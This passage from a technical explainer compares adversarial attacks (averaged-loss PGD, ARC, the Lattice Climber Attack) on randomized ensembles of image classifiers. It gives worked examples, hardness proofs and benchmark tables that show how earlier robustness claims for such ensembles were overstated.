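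The last step uses the zero-one loss, which averaged-loss PGD does not use during its search. ARC uses gradients only to propose a perturbation, then evaluates it by the ensemble's expected accuracy, which the attacker wants to lower.

The coefficient $\beta$ has to be large enough for the new perturbation to fool member $i$, whatever $\delta$ was before. Let $a$ be the advance that $\delta$ already makes toward boundary $i$. Adding $\beta g_i$ increases the advance to $a+\beta$, but rescaling then reduces it. The sum has length at most $\epsilon+\beta$, so the final advance is at least $\epsilon(a+\beta)/(\epsilon+\beta)$. This exceeds $\zeta_i$ if $\beta>\epsilon(\zeta_i-a)/(\epsilon-\zeta_i)$. For a member within reach, ARC therefore uses

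$$\beta=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon-\zeta_i}\,\big|\zeta_i-a\big|+\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small margin that Dbouk and Shanbhag set to $0.05\epsilon$. The closer a boundary is to the limit of the budget, the larger $\beta$ becomes. For the first member, $\delta$ is zero, and the rescaled perturbation simply points along $g_1$.

In the example at 120 degrees, ARC first sets $\delta=u_1$, which fools member 1 and lowers the expected accuracy to 1/2. This perturbation makes an advance of $-0.5$ toward boundary 2, so

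$$\beta=\frac{1}{0.15}\times 1.35+0.05=9.05.$$

After rescaling, the new perturbation moves 0.99 toward boundary 2 and 0.41 away from boundary 1. It fools member 2 but no longer fools member 1, so the expected accuracy is still 1/2. Dbouk and Shanbhag's stated rule accepts ties, so under it ARC ends by fooling member 2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe ARC as accepting only strict improvements, which would make it keep $u_1$. Both versions reach the lowest possible accuracy.

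### What the guarantee covers

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove in Theorem 5.1 that ARC is consistent for linear members. If some perturbation within the budget fools a member, that member's boundary must be less than $\epsilon$ away. If ARC has not already fooled another member when it reaches this one, the choice of $\beta$ ensures that it fools this one. ARC never accepts a perturbation that raises the expected accuracy, so later steps cannot undo the reduction.

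The order in which ARC attacks the members strengthens this guarantee. ARC fools the heaviest member that the attacker can fool before any lighter one, so the final loss is at least that member's sampling weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an attack that fooled only the lighter member would be consistent but would leave 90 percent accuracy. ARC leaves at most 10 percent if the heavier member can be fooled.

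Consistency is still a weak property when there are many members. Suppose ten equally weighted members can each be fooled by some allowed perturbation. ARC can satisfy its guarantee by fooling only one of them, which would leave expected accuracy at 90 percent, even if another perturbation would fool nine and lower it to 10 percent.

The guarantee also requires every member to classify the unaltered input correctly. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider this a mild condition because deep networks are usually very accurate on clean images, but adversarially trained networks are less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 ensemble that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the two members classified 76 and 78 percent of clean images correctly, so the condition fails for at least 24 percent of images.

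Gnecco Heredia and colleagues drop this condition. They call an attack effective if it raises the ensemble's error on every input where this is possible. They say that ARC is effective for linear members, but the following example shows that it is not. Suppose the attack directions are opposite, the budget is 1 and the weights are equal. Member 1 gets the input wrong, but would get it right if the input moved 0.5 along $u_2$. Member 2 gets it right, and its boundary is 0.3 away along $u_2$. Moving the input by 0.4 along $u_2$ makes both members wrong and reduces the expected accuracy from 1/2 to 0. ARC always uses the full budget, so when it attacks member 2 it moves the input by 1. This makes member 2 wrong but member 1 right, so the expected accuracy stays at 1/2.

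### ARC for neural networks

A network's boundaries are curved, and with more than two labels there are several of them. ARC approximates each member near the current image by a linear function, using a first-order Taylor expansion. Suppose the member currently answers $m$. For every other label $j$, let $h_j$ be the gap between the scores for $m$ and $j$, and let $\tilde w_j$ be the gradient of this gap. The estimated distance to the boundary between the two labels is

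$$\tilde\zeta_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\|\tilde w_j\|_q},$$

and ARC heads for the nearest boundary.

The nearest boundary isn't always the one with the second most likely label. If a network scores an image at 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", the gap is 1 to "dog" and 2 to "truck". But if the gradients of these gaps have lengths 2 and 8, the estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.25, so ARC tries to change the label to "truck".

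Because the approximation is accurate only near the current input, ARC works in rounds and limits each round's perturbation to length $\eta$, the step size. In each round, it goes through the members in order of weight and combines their directions as in the linear case, with $\eta$ in place of $\epsilon$ in the formula for $\beta$. It adds the result to the perturbation from earlier rounds and brings the total back within the budget. It then runs the actual networks and keeps the change only if expected accuracy does not rise.

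This check matters most for members that ARC has already fooled. ARC measures distances from the label a member currently gives, so the nearest boundary may lead back to the correct label. If crossing it would raise the ensemble's expected accuracy, ARC discards the step.

Searching for the nearest boundary is slow when a data set has many classes. On CIFAR-100, the attack has to check 99 boundaries for every member in each round. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that checking only four made the evaluation more than 14 times faster without weakening the attack. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, they got the best results with a step size of $\eta=\epsilon$, which lets a single round use the whole budget. Their averaged-loss PGD used steps of a quarter of the budget on CIFAR-10.

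The consistency guarantee doesn't extend to networks, because the estimated boundary may be in the wrong place, and then the formula for $\beta$ no longer ensures that the new perturbation fools the member. ARC will not make the ensemble more accurate than it was on the clean image, but it can miss a perturbation that fools one of the members.

### The same example at 60 degrees

ARC attacks one member at a time, which is a weakness when a single perturbation could fool several. Suppose the attack directions are 60 degrees apart instead of 120, with everything else unchanged. The bisector is now 30 degrees from each direction, so a perturbation of length 1 along it advances $\cos 30^\circ=0.866$ toward each boundary, just over the 0.85 needed to fool each member. Averaged-loss PGD follows the bisector, fools both members, and reduces the expected accuracy to 0.

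ARC again starts with $\delta=u_1$, which fools member 1 and advances $\cos 60^\circ=0.5$ toward boundary 2. The step coefficient for member 2 is

$$\beta=\frac{1}{0.15}\times 0.35+0.05\approx 2.38.$$

The sum $u_1+2.38\,u_2$ has length 3.01. After rescaling, its advance toward boundary 2 is $(0.5+2.38)/3.01\approx0.96$, which fools member 2. Its advance toward boundary 1 is $(1+2.38\times0.5)/3.01\approx0.73$, so it no longer fools member 1. ARC ends with an expected accuracy of 1/2.

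A smaller step, with any $\beta$ between about 0.90 and 1.11, would have fooled both members. ARC chooses a larger value because its formula is based on the worst case, in which rescaling shrinks the advance as much as possible. The larger step ensures that ARC fools member 2, but here the perturbation no longer fools member 1. The range of successful directions is also narrow, because a perturbation of length 1 fools both members only if it lies within 1.8 degrees of the bisector.

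The same calculation at other angles shows where each attack is better. The table gives the number of members each attack fools when both boundaries are 0.85 away and both weight vectors have length 1.

| Angle between attack directions | Averaged-loss PGD | ARC | Best possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 51° | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| About 51° to 64° | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| About 64° to 120° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

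Gnecco Heredia and colleagues ran this comparison numerically, with two linear members at equal distances, a Euclidean budget of 1 and 100 steps of averaged-loss PGD. They varied the angle from 0 to 180 degrees and also found that neither attack was better at every angle.

*Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2023), an earlier version of their work, describes the best attack for each possible arrangement of two members. If only one member can be fooled, the attacker should target it and ignore the other. If either can be fooled but no perturbation fools both, the attacker should target the one with the larger sampling weight. If some perturbation fools both, the attacker should look for it. An evaluator testing a neural network doesn't know in advance which case applies to a given image, so running both attacks and keeping the more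 damaging perturbation for each image is safer than relying on either one. With more than two members, however, both attacks may miss a perturbation that fools a larger group.

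## How much of the reported robustness survived?

Two groups attacked BAT in 2022, and both found that its ensembles scored lower under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, used a version of PGD that averages the members' probabilities instead of their logits. Dbouk and Shanbhag later described the two results as independent.

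### Retraining BAT and attacking it with ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT ensembles. Unlike in the original experiments, they used one adversarially trained network as both the baseline and the ensemble's first member, so any difference between the baseline's score and the ensemble's comes from the second member. They then trained a second network of the same design, as BAT prescribes.

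They tried five network designs on CIFAR-10, and one each on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They did this for both an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_2$ budget, which makes 16 ensembles.

They searched for the sampling weights that gave the highest accuracy under averaged-loss PGD, and the best weight for the first member was always about 0.9. They then ran ARC on the same ensembles with the same weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for 20-layer residual networks (ResNet-20), except on ImageNet, where the networks had 18 layers. The $\ell_2$ budget is 128/255, or about 0.5.

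| Data set and budget | First member alone, PGD | First member alone, ARC | Ensemble, averaged-loss PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 45.66 | 42.36 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 62.43 | 61.13 | 69.21 | 55.44 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 22.29 | 18.36 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 34.60 | 31.88 | 41.91 | 28.92 |
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 53.55 | 49.01 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
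| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 68.35 | 65.50 | 74.66 | 60.15 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 24.33 | 21.03 | 35.92 | 19.54 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 47.61 | 45.96 | 49.62 | 42.09 |

In the first row, the second member appears to add more than 15 points to the first member's accuracy under averaged-loss PGD. Under ARC, the ensemble's accuracy falls by 20 points, to below the baseline. For the other four designs on CIFAR-10, ARC lowers ensemble accuracy by 14 to 15 points with the $\ell_\infty$ budget and by 4 to 9 points with the $\ell_2$ budget. All 16 ensembles are less accurate under ARC than their first members are under PGD.

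That comparison is slightly unfair to the ensembles, because ARC is a little stronger than PGD even against a single network. When ARC attacks both, the ensemble's disadvantage in the first row shrinks from 5 points to 1.7. The ensemble still does worse than its first member in seven of the eight rows, by 0.9 to 5.7 points. The exception is SVHN with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, where the ensemble scores 3 points higher.

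### Checking the averaged attack

Choosing the weights with averaged-loss PGD inflates the score, because the search favors weights for which the attack works badly. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a range of weights, and ARC was the strongest attack at every weight they tried. Under ARC, accuracy was highest when the first member had all the weight, so the defender does best by discarding the second network.

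They also gave averaged-loss PGD more chances to succeed. The usual way to strengthen PGD is to run it from several random starting points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. Here it made the attack slightly weaker:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 ensemble | Accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ | Accuracy, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged-loss PGD | 61.10 | 69.21 |
| With one random start | 62.80 | 69.28 |
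| With ten random starts | 62.95 | 70.14 |
| ARC | 40.71 | 55.44 |

Going from one random start to ten can only raise the average loss, yet it also slightly raised the ensemble's accuracy. An attack with the right objective should not get worse with more attempts. Pinot and colleagues used three random starts as a safeguard in their own evaluation, and this result suggests that they did little to help. Changing the number of steps or the size of the budget did not help averaged-loss PGD match ARC either.

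The original PGD attack on BAT averaged logits, whereas this one averaged losses. Dbouk and Shanbhag tried both and found almost no difference. The same was true of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### A bound from attacking the members separately

An evaluator could have found the error in the first row without ARC. Under ordinary PGD, the first member is wrong on 54.34 percent of the images. If the system draws that member 90 percent of the time, an attacker who ignores the second member limits the ensemble's accuracy to

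$$1-0.9\times0.5434\approx0.511,$$

or 51.1 percent, even if the second member gets every attacked image right. Averaged-loss PGD gave 61.10 percent, so it missed the best attack by at least 10 points. The weight of 0.9 is approximate, but 61.10 percent would be too high for any weight above 0.72.

The same calculation, with a weight of 0.9, rules out the averaged-loss scores of all eight ensembles with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. For the $\ell_2$ budget, it rules out three of eight, one of them by less than a point. Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran the attack on the first member alone directly against the CIFAR-10 ensembles. When that member's weight was 0.8 or more, this attack did more damage than any averaged attack they tried.

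The bound becomes tighter if the attacker also targets the second member wherever the first holds out, as in the earlier calculation for the original BAT. That calculation assumed that the second member was easy to fool, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's measurements confirm it for their ensembles. The second member resisted perturbations made against the first, but PGD aimed at it reduced its accuracy in the first row to zero. This limits the ensemble's accuracy to

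$$0.5434\times0.1+0.4566\times0.9\approx0.465.$$

PGD aimed at one member at a time accounts for almost 15 of the 20 points by which ARC lowered the score. ARC's more elaborate way of combining directions accounts for the remaining 6.

More generally, suppose the first member has accuracy $a$ under attack, and the second has a weight $w$ of at most 1/2 and can be fooled on every image. The ensemble's accuracy is then at most

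$$a(1-w)+(1-a)w=a+w(1-2a).$$

If $a$ is above 1/2, adding the second member can only lower the accuracy. If $a$ is below 1/2, the second member can raise it by at most $w(1-2a)$, which is 0.9 points in the first row. It raises it by that much only if no perturbation fools both members at once.

This also explains the exception on SVHN. ARC left the first member with 49.01 percent accuracy and the second with none, so the ensemble's accuracy is at most 49.2 percent with a weight of 0.9, and at most 50 percent even with equal weights. ARC measured 52.01 percent, so it must have missed some damaging perturbations. The ensemble's 3-point advantage over its first member shrinks to at most 0.2 points. ARC alone would have overestimated this ensemble's robustness, though by much less than averaged-loss PGD.

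The original BAT ensemble passes the simpler test, but only just. The bound calculated earlier for its weight of 0.8 was 56.8 percent, and Pinot and colleagues reported 55. (Using the baseline's 42 percent instead of the first member's 46 would give 53.6 percent and make the reported score look impossible.)

The Carlini-Wagner result at the largest threshold, 0.8, is more suspicious. The ensemble's reported accuracy of 53 percent is possible only if the first member alone keeps at least 41 percent against that attack. The baseline kept 35 percent, so the first member would have to beat it by at least 6 points, compared with 4 under PGD. That could have happened, so the calculation does not prove that the attack was weak.

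### Averaging probabilities instead of logits

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in averaged ensembles, but they also tested BAT. They argued that averaging logits, as Pinot and colleagues had done, does not match a defense that draws one network, and averaged the probabilities instead. If $p_i$ is the probability that member $i$ gives the correct label, their attack uses PGD to maximize

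$$-\ln\sum_i\alpha_i\,p_i(x+\delta).$$

The BAT ensemble of nine-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 had 79.08 percent accuracy on clean images and 60.72 percent under the original attack. Perturbations made against the first member alone lowered accuracy to 54.60 percent, so here too an attacker did better by ignoring the second member. The new attack lowered it to 37.37 percent. A single adversarially trained network of the same design had 45.08 percent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and was slightly more accurate than the ensemble on clean images.

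The formula shows why this small change matters. If $L_i=-\ln p_i$ is member $i$'s cross-entropy, the gradient of the new objective is

$$\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,p_i\,\nabla L_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i\,p_i}.$$

Each member's gradient is now multiplied by $p_i$, the probability that member gives the correct label. A member whose $p_i$ is already near zero has almost no influence, so the attack can concentrate on the others. With linear members, the average cross-entropy instead gives a member more weight as its $p_i$ falls. Probability also stays between 0 and 1, like the zero-one loss, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. When the members are very confident, whether right or wrong, their average probability for the correct label is close to the ensemble's expected accuracy.

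In the earlier comparison of four perturbations, D, which fools one member very badly, had the highest average cross-entropy. The new attack ranks C, which fools both members, above D because C gives the correct label a lower average probability (0.40 versus 0.46). But it still ranks A, which fools neither, above B, which fools one. In the example with attack directions 120 degrees apart, it still follows the bisector and fools neither member. Averaging probabilities therefore does not guarantee success, even against linear members.

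BAT failed against both ARC, which treats its members separately, and the probability attack, which averages over them. The original evaluation's mistake was in which quantity it averaged, since averaging a different one was enough to expose the weakness. The results do not show which attack is stronger, because the two groups trained different networks.

Both groups refute the robustness measurements that Pinot and colleagues reported for BAT, but not their Theorem 2, which covers only attackers who are penalized for altering images.

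### Ensembles trained for diversity

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested ensembles without a weak second member to exploit. DVERGE, which Yang and colleagues published in 2020, trains several networks together so that a perturbation made against one rarely fools the others. Yang's group did not propose drawing one member at random, but their networks seem well suited to it. If an attacker could fool only one of three equally weighted members at a time, a randomized ensemble would still be right two thirds of the time.

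Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a randomized ensemble of three published DVERGE networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and drawn with equal probability. Each network classified about 87 percent of images correctly when the perturbations targeted one of the other two, but none withstood perturbations that targeted itself. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the ensemble kept 43.36 percent accuracy under averaged-loss PGD, close to the 45.66 percent of a single adversarially trained network of the same size. The ARC attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 14.88 percent.

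The single-member bound would not have exposed this error. Fooling one network completely while the others keep 87 percent accuracy leaves the ensemble with $(0+87+87)/3=58$ percent, which is higher than the score from averaged-loss PGD. To reach 14.88 percent, ARC had to find perturbations that worked on several members. Each image that at least one member still classifies correctly contributes at least 1/3 to the score, so there can be at most 45 percent of such images. All three members were wrong on the other 55 percent or more.

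Shared perturbations existed for most images, although perturbations made against one network rarely fooled another. The transfer test checks only whether an attack on one member works on the rest. An attacker who knows all the members can search for a perturbation that fools them together, so low transfer rates are weak evidence that no such perturbation exists.

Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the test with two other methods for training diverse ensembles. TRS (2021) makes the members smoother and their gradients less alike, while ADP (2019) trains members to differ in the probabilities they give to the less likely labels. ARC beat averaged-loss PGD on both, by a large margin on TRS and a smaller one on ADP. As with DVERGE, no individual network was robust to attacks aimed at it, and this kind of diversity did not make up for that.

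### Ensembles of independently trained robust networks

The results were different when every member was robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 for the $\ell_2$ budget, changing only the random starting parameters. Each network kept about 62 percent accuracy under attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag then combined the networks into equally weighted ensembles of increasing size.

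ARC was still stronger than averaged-loss PGD, but the difference was small compared with the difference for BAT. Accuracy rose with ensemble size under both attacks, but the gain was less than three points for eight networks. A stronger attack might shrink or remove this gain, since ARC can miss more of the possible damage as the ensemble grows.

Still, unlike BAT, this ensemble did not do worse than its own members, and it needed no special training method. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend independently trained networks as a baseline for any new randomized ensemble. With the same network design and budget, BAT kept 55 percent accuracy under ARC, less than one of these networks alone.

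## How hard is it to find the worst attack on a mixture?

With more than two members, a perturbation might fool many different groups of them, and neither averaged-loss PGD nor ARC searches for the best group. For each member $f_i$, let the error region $V_i$ be the set of perturbations within the budget that make the member wrong:

$$V_i=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\ f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}.$$

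The ensemble's loss at $\delta$ is the total sampling weight of the members whose error regions contain $\delta$. The worst attack is therefore a point shared by the error regions of the heaviest group of members that has such a point. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, who call the error regions "vulnerability regions", therefore treat the attack as a search over groups of members.

### Which members can one perturbation fool together?

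Four members form 15 non-empty groups. The table shows an example adapted from theirs, in which every member classifies the unaltered image correctly.

| Group size | A single perturbation can fool | No perturbation can fool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | |
| 2 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,4}, {3,4} | {2,4} |
| 3 | {1,2,3} | {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |
| 4 | | {1,2,3,4} |

The groups in the middle column, together with the empty group, form what Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the adversarial lattice. Adding a member to a group moves it up one level. A perturbation that fools a group also fools every smaller group inside it. But the attacker may be able to fool every smaller group without being able to fool the whole group. For example, it can fool any two of members 1, 3 and 4 at once, but not all three. A group is maximal if the attacker can't fool any larger group that contains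 it. Here the maximal groups are {1,2,3}, {1,4} and {3,4}.

(The paper's own drawing leaves out {2,3}, because it counts only perturbations that fool exactly the members named. In this example, every perturbation that fools members 2 and 3 also fools member 1.)

An effective attack, as defined earlier, raises the ensemble's error whenever this is possible. A maximal attack always ends at a maximal group, and an optimal attack always reaches the highest possible loss. How much these properties differ depends on the sampling weights:

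| Weights of members 1 to 4 | Loss at {1,2,3} | Loss at {1,4} | Loss at {3,4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With the weights in the second row, an effective attack might fool only member 1 and reach a loss of 0.1. A maximal attack reaches at least 0.4, and an optimal one reaches 0.8. The largest group gives the lowest loss of the maximal groups because it leaves out the member with the most weight.

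### Why the best attack is hard to compute

If the members are linear classifiers with two labels, each one is wrong exactly when the perturbation $\delta$ satisfies a linear inequality. Checking whether one perturbation can fool every member of a given group is then a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. The difficulty is choosing the group, because twenty members form more than a million groups and each additional member doubles the number.

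Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for equally weighted linear members and a suitably chosen budget, deciding whether any perturbation reaches a given loss is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

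Meunier and colleagues had already sketched a simple reason why the best attack is hard to find. In their example, the input is at the origin, its correct label is 1, and member $i$ answers with the sign of $\theta_i^\top x$. The attacker wants a $\delta$ that makes $\theta_i^\top\delta$ negative for as many members as possible. Now suppose $\delta$ holds the weights of a linear classifier, and each data point $z_i$ has a label $t_i$ of 1 or $-1$. Setting $\theta_i=-t_iz_i$ makes the product negative exactly when the classifier labels that point correctly. Finding the best attack is therefore the same as finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, which is known to be NP-hard.

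The sketch counts a product of zero as an error, so $\delta=0$ already fools every member and the problem becomes trivial. Counting a zero product as correct fixes this.

Perdomo and Singer use a different reduction, from the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. In their construction the input is again at the origin, and member $i$ uses only coordinate $i$ and is wrong if the attacker raises it above zero. The attacker can fool any group of members by raising their coordinates and lowering the others, so a loss of exactly $B$ is possible only if some of the sampling weights add up to $B$. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the attacker can reach a loss of 0.7 but not 0.6.

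This proves that it is hard to decide whether an attack can reach a specified loss exactly. But an attacker wants the highest loss, which is easy to find in this construction because raising every coordinate slightly fools every member.

Moving the boundaries away from the input makes the example more realistic and removes the easy solution. Suppose member $i$ is wrong only if the attacker raises coordinate $i$ by at least $d_i$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, a single perturbation can fool a group exactly when the squares of its members' distances $d_i$ add up to at most $\epsilon^2$. The attacker must find the group with the largest total weight in the mixture that can be fooled within this budget. This is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity, and it is NP-hard.

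For example, let the budget be 1 and consider three members:

| Member | Sampling weight | Distance to boundary | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Fooling A leaves too little budget to fool another member, so the loss is 0.4. Fooling B and C together uses 0.72 of the available 1 and gives a loss of 0.6. If the weights were equal, the attacker could take the nearest boundaries first. The theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues shows that equal weights don't make the problem easy in general, when the boundaries can face in any direction.

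### Small ensembles of linear members

These hardness results apply as the number of members grows. Perdomo and Singer show that for a fixed number of linear members, an algorithm can find the best attack in time polynomial in the number of input dimensions.

Their method uses the fact that $M$ classifiers with $k$ labels divide the input space into at most $k^M$ regions, and each member predicts the same label throughout a region. For linear members the regions are convex, so the attacker can compute the smallest perturbation that reaches each one. The best attack is the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. Five members give at most 32 regions with two labels, 243 with three and 100,000 with ten.

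Perdomo and Singer used this exact method to measure how far simpler attacks fall short of the worst one. They trained five linear classifiers on images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, and hid a random 75 percent of the pixels from each classifier so that their boundaries would differ. They then attacked 100 images that all five classified correctly. With equal weights, the best attack on any single member reduced the mixture's accuracy to 80 percent, the accuracy when one member in five is wrong. An attack on the averaged ensemble reduced it to 31.4 percent, and the exact attack reduced it to 12 percent.

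The worst attack on a mixture of five undefended ImageNet networks could not be computed exactly. The attack used instead was PGD on the sum of the members' reverse hinge losses, which are zero for any member that is already wrong. It lowered the mixture's accuracy to 16.2 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for an attack on the averaged ensemble. Nobody knows how much further the best attack would have lowered it.

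### Exact verification of small networks

Deciding whether a single perturbation fools every member is easy when the members are linear, but it becomes hard for networks because a network's error region can have a complicated shape. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) proves that the problem is NP-hard for networks.

Gross and colleagues nevertheless built a verifier that can answer such questions exactly for small networks of rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The verifier describes each unit with linear inequalities and a variable that can only be 0 or 1, which turns the whole ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program. A solver then either finds an attack or proves that none exists. They also tried a satisfiability solver, which works with logical formulas.

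Gross and colleagues assume an unusual attacker, one who knows the classifiers but not how the defender chooses among them, and who may randomize over several perturbations. They call an ensemble robust at level $\alpha$ if every randomized attack within the budget has an average loss below $\alpha$ against at least one classifier. If this property holds, then by the minimax theorem some choice of sampling weights keeps the adversarial risk on those images below $\alpha$, even against an attacker who knows the weights. The proof doesn't identify those weights, so it doesn't certify an ensemble whose weights the defender has already fixed.

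The experiments used two or three networks and two to four images at a time, reduced to sizes from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 pixels. The networks distinguished two handwritten digits or two traffic signs. The mixed-integer solver settled most cases, usually within a minute, whereas the satisfiability solver never proved an ensemble robust within the two-hour limit. For one ensemble of three traffic-sign networks, the mixed-integer solver proved robustness in 17 seconds when the pixel changes could total at most 0.01. With a limit of 0.1, it reached no result within two hours.

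Most of the robustness proofs that Gross and colleagues report are for $\alpha=1$, so they rule out only an attack that fools every network on every image in the test. The solver's attacks are more informative. In eleven cases with larger budgets, they fooled every network on every image, for a loss of 1, while the best attack designed for a single network reached a loss of only 0.25 to 0.75.

CIFAR-10 images and the networks in randomized ensembles are far larger than these, so evaluators still have to rely on attacks that may not find the worst perturbation.

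### How the Lattice Climber Attack works

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues introduced the Lattice Climber Attack (LCA) in their 2023 draft and published the full version in 2025. LCA builds a group of fooled members one at a time, looking for a perturbation that fools them all.

For linear members with two labels, it starts with an empty pool $P$ and no perturbation. It adds a member to the pool and runs PGD from the current perturbation to minimize the pool's average reverse hinge loss:

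$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\max\big(y f_i(x+\delta),\,0\big).$$

If the loss reaches zero, the new perturbation fools the whole pool, so LCA keeps both the perturbation and the new member. Otherwise, LCA removes that member and returns to the previous perturbation. It then tries the next member and stops once it has tried them all.

Perdomo and Singer proved that PGD can minimize this loss when the members are linear. PGD concentrates on the members that are still right. In the earlier example, where the attack directions are 60 degrees apart and ARC fools only one of the two members, LCA can therefore find the narrow region where both are wrong. If no such region exists, LCA keeps the perturbation that fools one member, as ARC would.

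Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that LCA is maximal for linear members, provided that the step size and number of steps suit the problem. A member that cannot be fooled together with a small pool still cannot be fooled together with it once the pool grows, so one pass through the members is enough. LCA therefore needs at most $M$ joint attacks, rather than one for each of the $2^M-1$ possible groups.

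LCA's result depends on the order in which it tries the members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues recommend going from the largest sampling weight to the smallest, which makes LCA optimal for two linear members if the inner PGD works. With three members, LCA can fail even in this order. In the knapsack example, it would start with A, fail to add B or C, and stop at a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Any order that starts with B or C finds the better group. Running LCA with several random orders and keeping the best result would make it stronger but take more computation.

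They also write that a maximal attack is automatically effective. This is true if every member classifies the unaltered input correctly, but not otherwise. Suppose four members have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the two middle members misclassify the unaltered input, so the loss is 0.5. Some perturbation also fools the lightest member and raises the loss to 0.6, but the heaviest member is wrong only where the other three are right. LCA starts with the heaviest member and ends with a loss of 0.4, which is lower than the loss on the unaltered input.

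### From linear members to networks

The version of LCA for networks avoids this problem by checking the ensemble's expected error. Whenever it finds a perturbation with a higher expected error than the current one, it keeps the new perturbation and resets the pool to the members that now misclassify the input. A member can therefore drop out of the pool if that allows the attack to fool members with more weight.

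LCA aims for the wrong label with the highest score and minimizes $\max(s_y-s_j,0)$, where $s_y$ is the member's score for the correct label and $s_j$ is its score for the chosen wrong label. ARC instead aims for the label with the nearest boundary.

PGD may now get stuck before it finds a perturbation that fools the whole pool, even if one exists, so LCA is no longer guaranteed to be maximal.

### Tests on linear classifiers

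Gnecco Heredia and colleagues first tested the attacks on random linear classifiers in 128 dimensions. They drew each weight vector uniformly from all directions and placed the boundaries at random distances from the input, often around a quarter of the budget. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each ensemble size, up to about 15 members.

LCA caused a higher average loss than ARC and averaged-loss PGD at every ensemble size. It also did best when Gnecco Heredia and colleagues varied the dimension and the distances. The average loss fell for all three attacks as the number of members grew. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so fooling each additional member uses up more of the attacker's budget. But the experiment does not show how much of the decline comes from attacks failing to find larger groups of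 members that can be fooled together, because they did not compute the best possible attack for these ensembles.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 ensembles

For their main test, they attacked ensembles of three, five or eight networks trained in different ways:

- ordinary training and adversarial training (AT)
- ADP, DVERGE and GAL, which train the members to be diverse (GAL does so by making their gradients less alike)
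- DVERGE combined with adversarial training
- MRBoost, the margin-boosting method of Zhang and colleagues
- BARRE, which trains members specifically for a randomized ensemble

The table gives expected accuracy in percent for the ensembles of five, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. "PGD" means averaged-loss PGD. All the members are ResNet-20s except in the last row.

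| Ensemble | No attack | PGD, 0.01 | ARC, 0.01 | LCA, 0.01 | PGD, 0.03 | ARC, 0.03 | LCA, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ADP | 88.8 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| GAL | 88.7 | 46.2 | 45.1 | 36.0 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| DVERGE | 89.9 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 42.1 | 35.3 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| AT | 77.9 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 65.2 | 47.2 | 49.2 | 42.7 |
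| DVERGE with AT | 84.0 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 70.2 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 39.9 |
| BARRE | 76.3 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 46.1 |
| MRBoost | 73.7 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 62.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 41.5 |
| MRBoost, ResNet-18 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 70.2 | 47.1 | 51.4 | 46.5 |

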